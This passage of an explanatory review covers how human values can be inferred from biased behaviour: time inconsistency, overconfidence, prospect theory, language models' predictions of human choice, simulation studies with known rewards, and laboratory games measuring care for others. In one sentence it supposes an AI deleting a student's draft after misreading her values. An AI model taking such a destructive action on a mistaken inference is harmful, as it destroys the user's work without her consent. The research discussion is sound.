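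In a third example, the same person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the cafe once, by the detour. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, and a higher one if the analyst initially considers very random choice less likely. The detour is strong evidence because someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to take it. When Evans and colleagues removed time inconsistency from the model, doughnuts became the more likely preference, with the detour explained as noise.

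A model that allows only for noise infers preferences essentially from how often a person chooses each option. If a woman buys doughnuts three times in four and β is 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a difference in value of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of doughnuts. The result is the same even if she set out for the cafe every time and bought the doughnuts because she gave in to temptation on the way.

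### Wrong beliefs, missed details and short plans

An overconfident person plans with the wrong chances of success. If the true chance is p, a simple way to write the bias is

believed chance = p + c × (1 − p)

where c is 0 for someone who judges accurately and 1 for someone who is always certain of success. Suppose Ana can pay $30 to enter a competition with a $100 prize. Her true chance is 20%, but her c is 0.25, so she believes it is 40%. Entering seems to her to be worth 40 − 30 = $10, although it will lose her $10 on average. An analyst who assumes that she knows the odds would need to value the prize at $200 to explain her behaviour. The analyst could discover the mistake by finding out what she would pay for the prize outright, because in this formula the bias disappears when success is certain.

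Evans and colleagues represent a false belief about a particular fact, such as whether the noodle shop is open, in much the same way. The person acts on a probability that may be wrong. She corrects it by Bayes' rule once she sees the sign on the door, whereas an overconfident person makes the same kind of mistake at the next competition.

People also overlook things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who gain 100 for reaching a goal, lose 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lose 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car on it slips sideways 40% of the time. Before setting off, each driver picks a set of objects to think about and ignores the rest:

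P(set of objects) is proportional to e^(value of the resulting plan − number of objects + bias)

A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one patch and avoids a second. A driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. An analyst who assumed this second driver was paying full attention might conclude that the driver does not mind crashing.

Banerjee and colleagues then tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from their routes. They estimated the bias about cones more accurately than the bias about parked cars. Parked cars matter so much to the plan that drivers tend to think about them whatever their bias, so it is hard to infer that bias from their routes. This makes correcting biases harder, because the ones that could do the most damage were the hardest to measure. The test also used the same model to generate the routes and to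 interpret them, whereas real drivers' routes would not come from that model.

Limited planning is another source of error. Someone at the door of the doughnut shop who thinks only about the next moment considers the 10 but not the −8. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who search for a plan with limited effort, act on what they have found so far and then search again. In this model, a person can fail because planning is difficult, even if she makes no mistakes in carrying out her plans.

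Planning only a few steps ahead can be hard to tell from impatience. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that giving the future no weight is equivalent to planning a single step ahead. They model both short planning and impatience in one planner, along with a tendency to repeat earlier actions and occasional random lapses. Their subjects were language models playing games about shared resources. Estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others.

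The best evidence about planning depth in people comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Its planner contains several sub-planners that share one reward function. Each adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. Another component weights the sub-planners according to the current situation, so the model can represent a person who plans further ahead in some situations than in others.

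On episodes that Kim and colleagues had kept out of training, this raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers, compared with a standard IRL method that assumes unlimited foresight. The inferred reward function stayed consistent with the standard one, so the improvement came from a better account of how people plan. A planner with more adjustable parts has an advantage in prediction anyway, but the inferred planning depths also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which is reassuring.

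### Gains, losses and probabilities

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, deals with choices under risk. It also covers one kind of framing, in which people react differently to the same outcome depending on whether it looks like a gain or a loss. They judge outcomes against a reference point, such as what they already have or what they expected. They also feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the formulas are

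value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

Suppose Ana receives a bonus of $400. If she expected $300, she has gained $100, which is worth 100^0.88, or about 58. If she expected $500, she has lost $100, which is worth about −129. An analyst who sees only the $400 can't predict how she will react, and so must also estimate her reference point.

In prospect theory, people also replace each probability with a decision weight:

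weight of p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61, which makes a 5% chance count as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. Ana would therefore prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a certain $5 (a value of 7.6 against 4.1), but she would prefer a certain $95 to a 95% chance of $100 (55 against 46). Losses reverse both preferences. She would pay $5 to avoid a 5% risk of losing $100, but she would accept a 95% risk of losing $100 rather than lose $95 for certain.

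To use the theory for inference, an analyst replaces each option's average value in the Boltzmann formula with the sum of these weighted values. This treats loss aversion as an error in the planner, but whether it is an error is disputed. An analyst who thinks losses simply hurt more would put the 2.25 in the reward function instead.

Two papers from 2017 added attitudes to risk to IRL. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* models a person who learns by trial and error using a value function based on prospect theory, and estimates that function's parameters from the person's behaviour. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* uses risk measures from finance, such as the average of the worst outcomes, to describe people who care about more than the average outcome.

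### How people explain each other's choices

Testing any of these models requires a standard for correct inference, and nobody can look up what Alice really wants. Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with those of human judges, reasoning that people have a lot of practice at working out what others want in everyday situations.

In their first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, followed by either Alice's walk or Beth's. They then rated several explanations for that last walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

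In the second experiment, people saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the first route and 40 for the second. Most matched something the model could represent, and the three most likely types of explanation for each route were the same for the model and for people. Both favored false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. The model ranks temptation lower because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of values.

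The third experiment used the three walks with two doughnut meals and one cafe meal. Of 50 people, 54% thought that the person preferred the cafe, close to the model's 59%. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split, which weakens its support for the model. The result still counts against the idea that people simply go by the most frequent choice, because someone who did that would have answered "doughnuts".

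*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that 18-month-old infants allow for people's mistakes when inferring their goals, and offer to help. The paper extends the model of limited planning to include people who confuse one goal with a similar one, or who carry out an action they never planned.

Other experiments suggest that people treat each other as rational. In a 2017 study by Alan Jern and colleagues, participants saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking one sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants' rankings correlated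 at 0.98 with those of a Boltzmann-rational model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation was still at least 0.90.

People may assume rational choice by default and consider biases when they can see a likely cause, which would reconcile these results. Jern's participants saw nothing that suggested a bias, while the map showed a doughnut shop right on Alice's route. People may also underestimate the biases they recognise. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people predicted how others would choose between gambles. They correctly predicted when others would seek or avoid risk, but expected both tendencies to be weaker than they were. A system that learned to match human judges would therefore tend to correct too little for biases.

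### What language models predict about people

Language models learn from a huge amount of writing about human behaviour, so a developer might hope they already contain a good model of human choice. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking five language models what people would choose when offered two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from a collection of more than 13,000.

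When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy. GPT-4o's predictions matched the real choices only moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.61. When the models answered without reasoning first, their predictions were less rational but no more accurate, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people did.

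They then gave the models Jern's task. GPT-4o's rankings of the choices between sweets correlated at 0.97 with the human rankings. So although it was poor at predicting what people do, it was very good at reproducing what people conclude about each other. Someone who checked only whether the model's judgements of others seemed sensible would probably not notice its poor predictions.

Liu and colleagues ran these tests on models from 2024, and later work found a more mixed pattern. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but the advanced models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. A single parameter for how rational the model thinks people are would not capture this difference.

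One likely source of excess rationality is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychological experiments. In almost every comparison, the raw model predicted people better than the assistant made from it. The average effect was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the raw models kept improving. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite the human errors a raw model has picked up. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details barely changed how well they predicted that person.

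A language model can also make human-like choices without reaching them the way people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of products, describing some purchases as treats and others as practical. According to the theory they were testing, people pay more attention to quality and less to price when they think of a purchase as a treat. All 12 models chose the premium version more often for treats, on average more than twice as often. But when Sun and colleagues varied price and quality separately, only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both more attention to quality and less to price. If the theory is right about people, most of these models reached similar choices by a different process.

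### Why a good prediction can leave the values unknown

Researchers can train a model directly on what people do instead of writing down biases one at a time. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They kept a tenth of the participants out of training and compared how well Centaur and specialised models from psychology, including one based on prospect theory, predicted those participants' choices.

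Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a familiar two-option game, or moved to logic problems, which were not in its training data. In the 2026 study of assistant training, Centaur still predicted people better than the raw model it was built from on tasks outside Centaur's training data.

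Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish, because a model predicting the next choice is given all the person's earlier ones. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play one game using only its own earlier choices, and its scores were close to human ones. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which tested Centaur partly on the same game, finds that it predicts human choices well but is much worse at generating human-like behaviour. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur continued to follow old rules much more often than people did after the rules changed.

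Some critics suspected that Centaur merely continues patterns in a person's earlier choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained similar models, then blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. This removed about 76% of the models' gains from training, so the models had been using the content of the tasks. Oh and Gobet also matched Centaur's accuracy on new participants with a model less than a hundredth of its size, although larger models remained better on new kinds of experiment.

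Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur proposes no mechanism. They argue that a theory of the mind should rule out some behaviour, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, but that Centaur could learn to reproduce this as readily as real behaviour. Oh and Gobet agree that such models explain nothing about how people arrive at a choice, but see them as a way to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Psychologists can then see how far their own theories could still improve.

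For inferring values, the missing mechanism matters more than the remaining prediction errors. The person who buys doughnuts three times in four may value doughnuts 1.1 more than the cafe, or she may value the cafe 1 more than doughnuts but feel a pull towards doughnuts worth 2.1 whenever she passes the shop. Both accounts predict doughnuts 75% of the time, so they score the same on any test of prediction. Centaur could output 75% without distinguishing between them.

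Observing her in new situations helps to distinguish the two accounts, but only up to a point. If she orders lunch the night before, when no shop is in sight, the first account still predicts doughnuts 75% of the time, and the second only 27%. If she orders from the cafe, an analyst who has assumed that temptation works only at the door will conclude that she prefers the cafe. But another analyst could say that she cares about looking sensible when she plans and about pleasure when she eats, and that she really wants the doughnut. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, reports a similar example from Owain Evans, in which someone promises to clean the house and then can't resist a party: "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?"

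A perfect version of Centaur would predict the order, the doughnut and the party. The analyst would then know everything the person would do but not why, which is where Armstrong and Mindermann's proof starts.

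## Simulations in which the true values are known

Evans and colleagues' model agreed with human judges, but judges can be wrong about what someone wants, so their agreement doesn't show that an inference is right. Asking people to state their own values doesn't show this either. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters who misjudge which biases affect the answers will stay wrong about the values and never find out. Experimenters also can't choose which biases a volunteer has.

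Researchers can avoid both problems by simulating the person. They write a reward function, pick a planner with a chosen bias and have a computer generate the behaviour. They then give only the behaviour to the method they are testing, and compare the reward function it infers with the one they wrote. The main studies of this kind date from 2019 to 2022 and use small mazes and simple driving games. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added recorded traffic scenes and the play of real people.

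### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner uses to work out how good it is to be in a given state:

value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

The average weights each possible next outcome by its probability, and the discount factor γ sets how much the future counts. Chan and colleagues create a biased planner by changing one part of the equation, and an adjustable number controls the strength of the bias.

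| Part of the equation | Change | Simulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the highest value | Make better actions only more likely | Random error (the Boltzmann formula) |
| Probabilities of what happens next | Raise each one to the power n, then rescale | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Probabilities of what happens next | Multiply each one by e^(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
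| Reward | Replace it with a logarithm and multiply losses by c | Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale |
| Adding present and future | Give weight to the highest single reward | Caring only about the peak of an experience |
| Discount factor | Lower it, stop after h steps or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness (myopia) |

Suppose a step on ice takes a walker where she intends 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. With n = 2, she believes it will take her where she intends 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94% of the time, so she walks closer to the holes than she should.

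Chan and colleagues score each inference by its log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward function. An analyst who considers four candidates equally likely gives the true one a probability of 25%, for a log loss of 1.39. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 4.6 at 1%.

### When a biased person reveals more than a rational one

Chan and colleagues found that an analyst who knows exactly how a person is biased can sometimes infer that person's reward function better than a perfect planner's. They had expected the perfect planner's to be the easiest to infer. They ran the test in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. After 30 observed actions, the analyst did better than with a perfect planner for at least one strength of every type of bias except loss aversion.

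Their driving example shows how this can happen. A simulated driver has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars under all four. One who plans only three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but goes off the road to overtake the car in front if speed matters enough. So only the short-sighted driver's behaviour depends on how much the driver cares about speed.

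| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Watching the driver with the longest horizon left the analyst with no reason to favour any of the four candidate reward functions. Watching the most short-sighted driver was about as informative as ruling out two of the four. The far-sighted driver's values are hidden because the same manoeuvre suits all four reward functions, so an AI that only had to drive in this situation would lose little by not knowing them. Not knowing them would matter in a situation where the four reward functions called for different manoeuvres.

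Random error can be informative too. If β is 1 and one option is worth 1 more than another, a Boltzmann-rational person picks it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, 88%. A perfectly rational person picks it every time in both cases, so their choices reveal which option is better but not by how much. Chan and colleagues prove that for some choices, a perfectly rational person's behavior reveals nothing about the reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational person's exact choice probabilities reveal all of it.

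These gains over learning from a rational person require a precise model of the bias. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but did not test this.

### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of person

Chan and colleagues also gave the analyst the wrong model, which treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational. The resulting inferences were so poor that the analyst could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping the starting probabilities.

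Evidence can be worse than no evidence. In one simulated maze, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps she considers. An analyst who allows only for random error concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. As with the smoker, seeing the same choice repeatedly makes the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion, and the probability of the true reward function falls below its starting value.

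Getting the type of bias right mattered more than getting its strength right. In many of the tests, an analyst with the right type but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an analyst who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor. Skalse and Abate's theorems give no guarantee for an analyst with the wrong discount rate, but these simulations are some evidence that the typical error is milder than the worst case, at least in small environments.

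A flexible reward function did not make up for a wrong planner when Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice. They gave a standard IRL method the driver's true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, the amount of random error and the discount rate. The best-fitting model still drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the model mostly crossed the first.

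Banerjee and colleagues then simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They recovered each driver's habits fairly reliably from 80 short drives totaling about 12 minutes. In both tests the analyst knew what the drivers wanted, apart from the imaginary ice bonus. Inferring values and habits of attention together would be harder.

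### Learning the bias from data

A detailed model can also contain the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An analyst whose model includes hyperbolic discounting, but not the tendency to underestimate how long work will take, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

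Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour. Their planner is a neural network that takes in a maze and a reward function and gives a probability for each move in each square. Its structure approximates ten rounds of the Bellman equation, but training can adjust the numbers inside it to fit a person's biases. The planner is "differentiable", which means a computer can calculate how a small change to any of those numbers, or to the reward function, would change the predicted moves. Training can therefore improve the predictions by adjusting the planner while the rewards are fixed, or by adjusting the rewards while the planner is fixed.

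Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof applies to any such method, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in every maze, but that still leaves open the possibility that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and plans backwards. To exclude it, they tried two alternatives:

- **Some known rewards.** The analyst knows the person's reward function in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes, learns the planner from those and then infers the rewards in the other 1,000.
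- **Near-rationality.** The analyst knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person plans fairly well. Training starts from a network that imitates a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The simulated people included a perfect planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and a myopic person who saw only nearby rewards. An overconfident person overestimated the probability of the most likely result of each move, and so took short routes past heavy penalties. An underconfident person made long detours around dangers that were unlikely to matter. Each type was simulated with and without random error, for a total of twelve. The score is the reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

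| Simulated person | Network, assumes perfect choice | Network, assumes random error only | Network, learns from some known rewards | Network, learns from a near-rational start | Exact planner, assumes perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, with random error | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
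| Naive, with random error | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner gained 7 to 10 points over assuming only random error. For the overconfident person, learning from a near-rational start did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions. Its main advantage was avoiding severe failures, such as the 7% in the third row.

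The last column shows the effect of replacing the network with an exact calculation. For a perfect planner, this raised the score from about 87% to 98%, a larger gain than learning biases gave on average. The exact planner also did well with most biased people who made no random errors, even though it assumed they had no bias. It failed badly with some who did make random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases had a real benefit, but that it was smaller than the loss from approximate planning, and that the idea would need better networks to be practical.

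They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without the near-rational start. The average score fell to 2.6%, yet this version best predicted moves when the walls of the maze changed. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version with the near-rational start and 26% for the exact planner, whose inferred rewards were nearly perfect. Accuracy is a rough measure because several moves are often equally good. Still, the version that predicted best had inferred almost worthless rewards, and a researcher studying real people could not have discovered that.

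### How accurate a model needs to be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small mistake in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred values. The result applies when a person chooses from a continuous range of actions. For any model, any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half the largest possible.

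Suppose Ana can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an analyst who sees her choose a setting at the very top infers that she likes high settings. She may instead like low settings but feel a strong pull towards a range around that exact setting, so narrow that she still rarely chooses it. The analyst would then infer the reverse of her true preference, even though the model's choice probabilities are almost the same as hers.

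Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the actions that the analyst happened to see. Under an extra condition, they prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c describes how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed rewards move away from the best-fitting ones. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error in the rewards is at most 0.2. Because the formula limits the squared error, halving that limit would require cutting the divergence to a quarter of its value.

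The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate won't make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple maze in which a sensible person violates this condition. A sensible person also violates it when one path leads to a choice between prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, and another leads to a prize worth 6. The first path is better only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so seeing someone take it is evidence for both low and high values of θ.

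Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases, but these are very loose. One of their mazes has five possible moves, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. In that maze, an error of 0.01 in the believed probabilities gives an upper limit of 750 on the divergence, while even a model that picks moves at random has a divergence of at most about 1.6.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the formula. In three mazes, Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or had not finished training.

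Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred rewards became more accurate as the assumed model was changed from a near-perfect pilot to this network. The reward in this test was only the location of the landing pad, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would recover what someone values in life.

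The guarantee also assumes that a correct model would identify a single reward function, so it leaves out the ambiguity described in the impossibility proofs. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the guarantee when its conditions did not hold could unknowingly make a catastrophic inference.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a related guarantee for experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective of a task. With enough data, the inferred rewards work about as well in new environments as the expert's behaviour does. A wrong β is harmless in this setting if the error is small, because it only rescales the rewards. But the proof assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Banerjee and colleagues' driver probably doesn't meet this condition, because no ice bonus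 could reproduce the driver's neglect of ice.

### People who are still learning what they like

These analysts all assume that the way a person chooses stays the same. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who are still learning about a task or their own tastes, such as a listener trying a new kind of music.

In the simplest example, a person has two actions, each of which can lead to an apple or a banana. Suppose each action is equally likely to give either fruit. If she knows this, she has no reason to prefer either action, so an analyst can't learn from her choices which fruit she likes. If she doesn't know the odds and gets an apple from the first action, she will lean towards repeating it if she prefers apples and towards switching if she prefers bananas. The analyst can then infer her taste from how her behaviour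 changes.

In a maze, learners revealed more about their reward function than experienced people did when choices were fairly random (β = 2), but less when choices were more reliable (β = 10). The analyst has to know whether the person is learning. An analyst who mistook a learner for an experienced person began by giving each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4%, and after 181 walks the probability of the true one was still barely above 4%. Treating an experienced person as a learner was about as bad.

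A roughly correct model of learning did much better. In Giles and Chan's simulations, a number between 0 and 1 sets how much the learner judges a move by everything that followed it rather than by its immediate result. When the true number was 0.5, an analyst who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Treating learners as experienced worked worst when they had just started, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

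*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses the same problem mathematically, using the example of a viewer who is discovering which films she likes. Suppose the analyst assumes only that, in the long run, her choices do about as well on average as always picking her favourite genre would. The analyst can then identify her favourite genre but nothing else. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers may find comedies almost as good or hate them.

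If her choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, she will keep watching other genres occasionally, and the analyst can infer how much she likes them from how often she watches them. If she learns quickly enough, the analyst's average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of films, so halving the error takes about four times as many films. The guarantee is weaker if she rarely picks some genres.

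### Assuming, specifying or learning a bias

The Boltzmann-rational model takes little computation, and in Shah and colleagues' mazes it led to about 80% of the possible reward. However, collecting more data of the same kind does not reveal its mistakes.

A model with specific biases can do far better, and Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the model needn't be exact. But the analyst has to pick the right type of bias, and several types could fit the behaviour of the student with the late paper. Each added bias also adds parameters to estimate, and some are hard to recover from behaviour, as was the neglect of parked cars in Banerjee and colleagues' simulations.

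An analyst who learns the planner doesn't have to name the bias. But Shah and colleagues needed 8,000 demonstrations, each recording the person's choice in every square of a maze, which is more than any real person could supply. The method also replaced an assumption about the type of bias with one about near-rationality or known rewards, and its results depended heavily on that assumption, as the 2.6% score shows.

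Shah and colleagues favour a compromise that combines learning with what psychologists already know about biases. Kim and colleagues do this in a recent model of pedestrians and drivers, which assumes that people have limited foresight but learns from the data how far ahead they look. Training the model took more than four times as much computing as the standard method on one of the two tasks and about four times as much on the other. For chatbot training, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a smaller change, keeping the Boltzmann formula but letting β vary from one response to the next. Lowering β for every response to a question that invites bias would also discount the people who answered it well.

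When an analyst has little idea which biases are at work, it may be best to infer less. Chan and colleagues found that the starting probabilities can do better than a misguided inference. This gives an AI a reason to stay uncertain, and perhaps to ask, instead of acting on whatever values its model produces.

### What simulated people leave out

Simulated people usually have one main bias, with a fixed strength and a known formula, whereas real people have many at once, including some that psychologists haven't discovered. An analyst who identifies the right type in a simulation has chosen from a list that includes it, but every type on the list may be wrong for a real person. Shah and colleagues add that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use different rules of thumb for each. A planner that their method learned in one task would then lead to wrong inferences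 in another.

The programmer also decides what counts as a bias. When a simulated walker gives in to temptation and eats a doughnut, this is a mistake because of a reward value written into the program. No such value exists for a real person, who may not have a single reward function for an analyst to recover.

Studies of real behaviour have the opposite limitation, because people's true values are unknown. Kim and colleagues' planner predicted people's actions better than standard IRL, but simple imitation, which infers no values, beat the planner by about 4 percentage points for pedestrians and 8 for drivers. The rewards that the new planner inferred correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, almost as high as the correlation between two training runs of the new planner. Modelling how people plan more accurately had thus changed the inferred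 values very little. The standard method may have found roughly the right values despite its unrealistic planner, or both methods may have made the same mistake. The games had scores, but the players may also have cared about things that the scores left out, such as avoiding a fright.

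## Laboratory games that measure care for others

A driving game's score can leave out things its players care about, such as the welfare of other people. Economists have designed laboratory games that measure this concern in money. The players usually interact only once and stay anonymous, so helping a stranger brings no favour in return. A selfish player has an obvious best choice in each game, and the experimenter records how far people depart from it.

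### Three games and their usual results

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A selfish dictator keeps everything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than 100 papers and found that dictators gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023), a review of three decades of such research, put the typical average nearer 20%.

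The ultimatum game lets the second player refuse the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. Proposers offer about 40% of the money on average, but this is weak evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer who fears a refusal may offer as much. Refusals are stronger evidence against pure selfishness, because a selfish responder would accept any positive amount. A 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refuse about 16% of offers, and that they refuse low offers most often.

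In a public goods game, several players choose how much money to put into a common pot. Suppose four people have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the contributor. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing. Many people do contribute, although in repeated games contributions often fall very low by the last round.

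Small stakes do not explain these results. Fehr and Charness cite experiments with stakes of up to $10,000 in which people still gave up money to help or punish others.

### Three formulas for caring about others

The altruism weight w from Ana's example is the simplest way to add another person to the reward function:

value = own payoff + w × other's payoff

When a dictator divides $10, each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar, so the formula predicts that someone with w above 1 gives everything and someone with w below 1 gives nothing. Many real dictators give only part of the money. The formula also fails for a person who gives as a dictator but refuses a low offer as a responder, because giving requires a positive w and refusing requires a negative one.

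Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, whichever side of the gap they are on. For two players, their formula is

value = own payoff − envy × (amount by which the other is ahead) − guilt × (amount by which the other is behind)

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that the envy weight is at least as large as the guilt weight, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount, a kind of loss aversion in comparisons with others. They still assume that people choose rationally and change only the assumption about what people want.

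Suppose a proposer offers Ana $2 out of $10. If she accepts, the proposer is $6 ahead of her, so accepting is worth 2 − 6 × her envy weight. Refusing is worth 0, because both players then get nothing. She should refuse if her envy weight is above one third. With an envy weight of 0.8, accepting is worth −2.8, and at a β of 1 per dollar she refuses 94% of the time.

An analyst who assumes that Ana is selfish must treat her refusal as an error. At the same β, the selfish model gives the refusal a probability of 12%. If the sum rises to $100 and the offer to $20, that probability falls to about two in a billion. If she refuses such offers more often than not, the selfish model cannot explain her choices with any positive β.

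Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a third formula in 2002. In their model, people care about the worst-off person and about the total:

value = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

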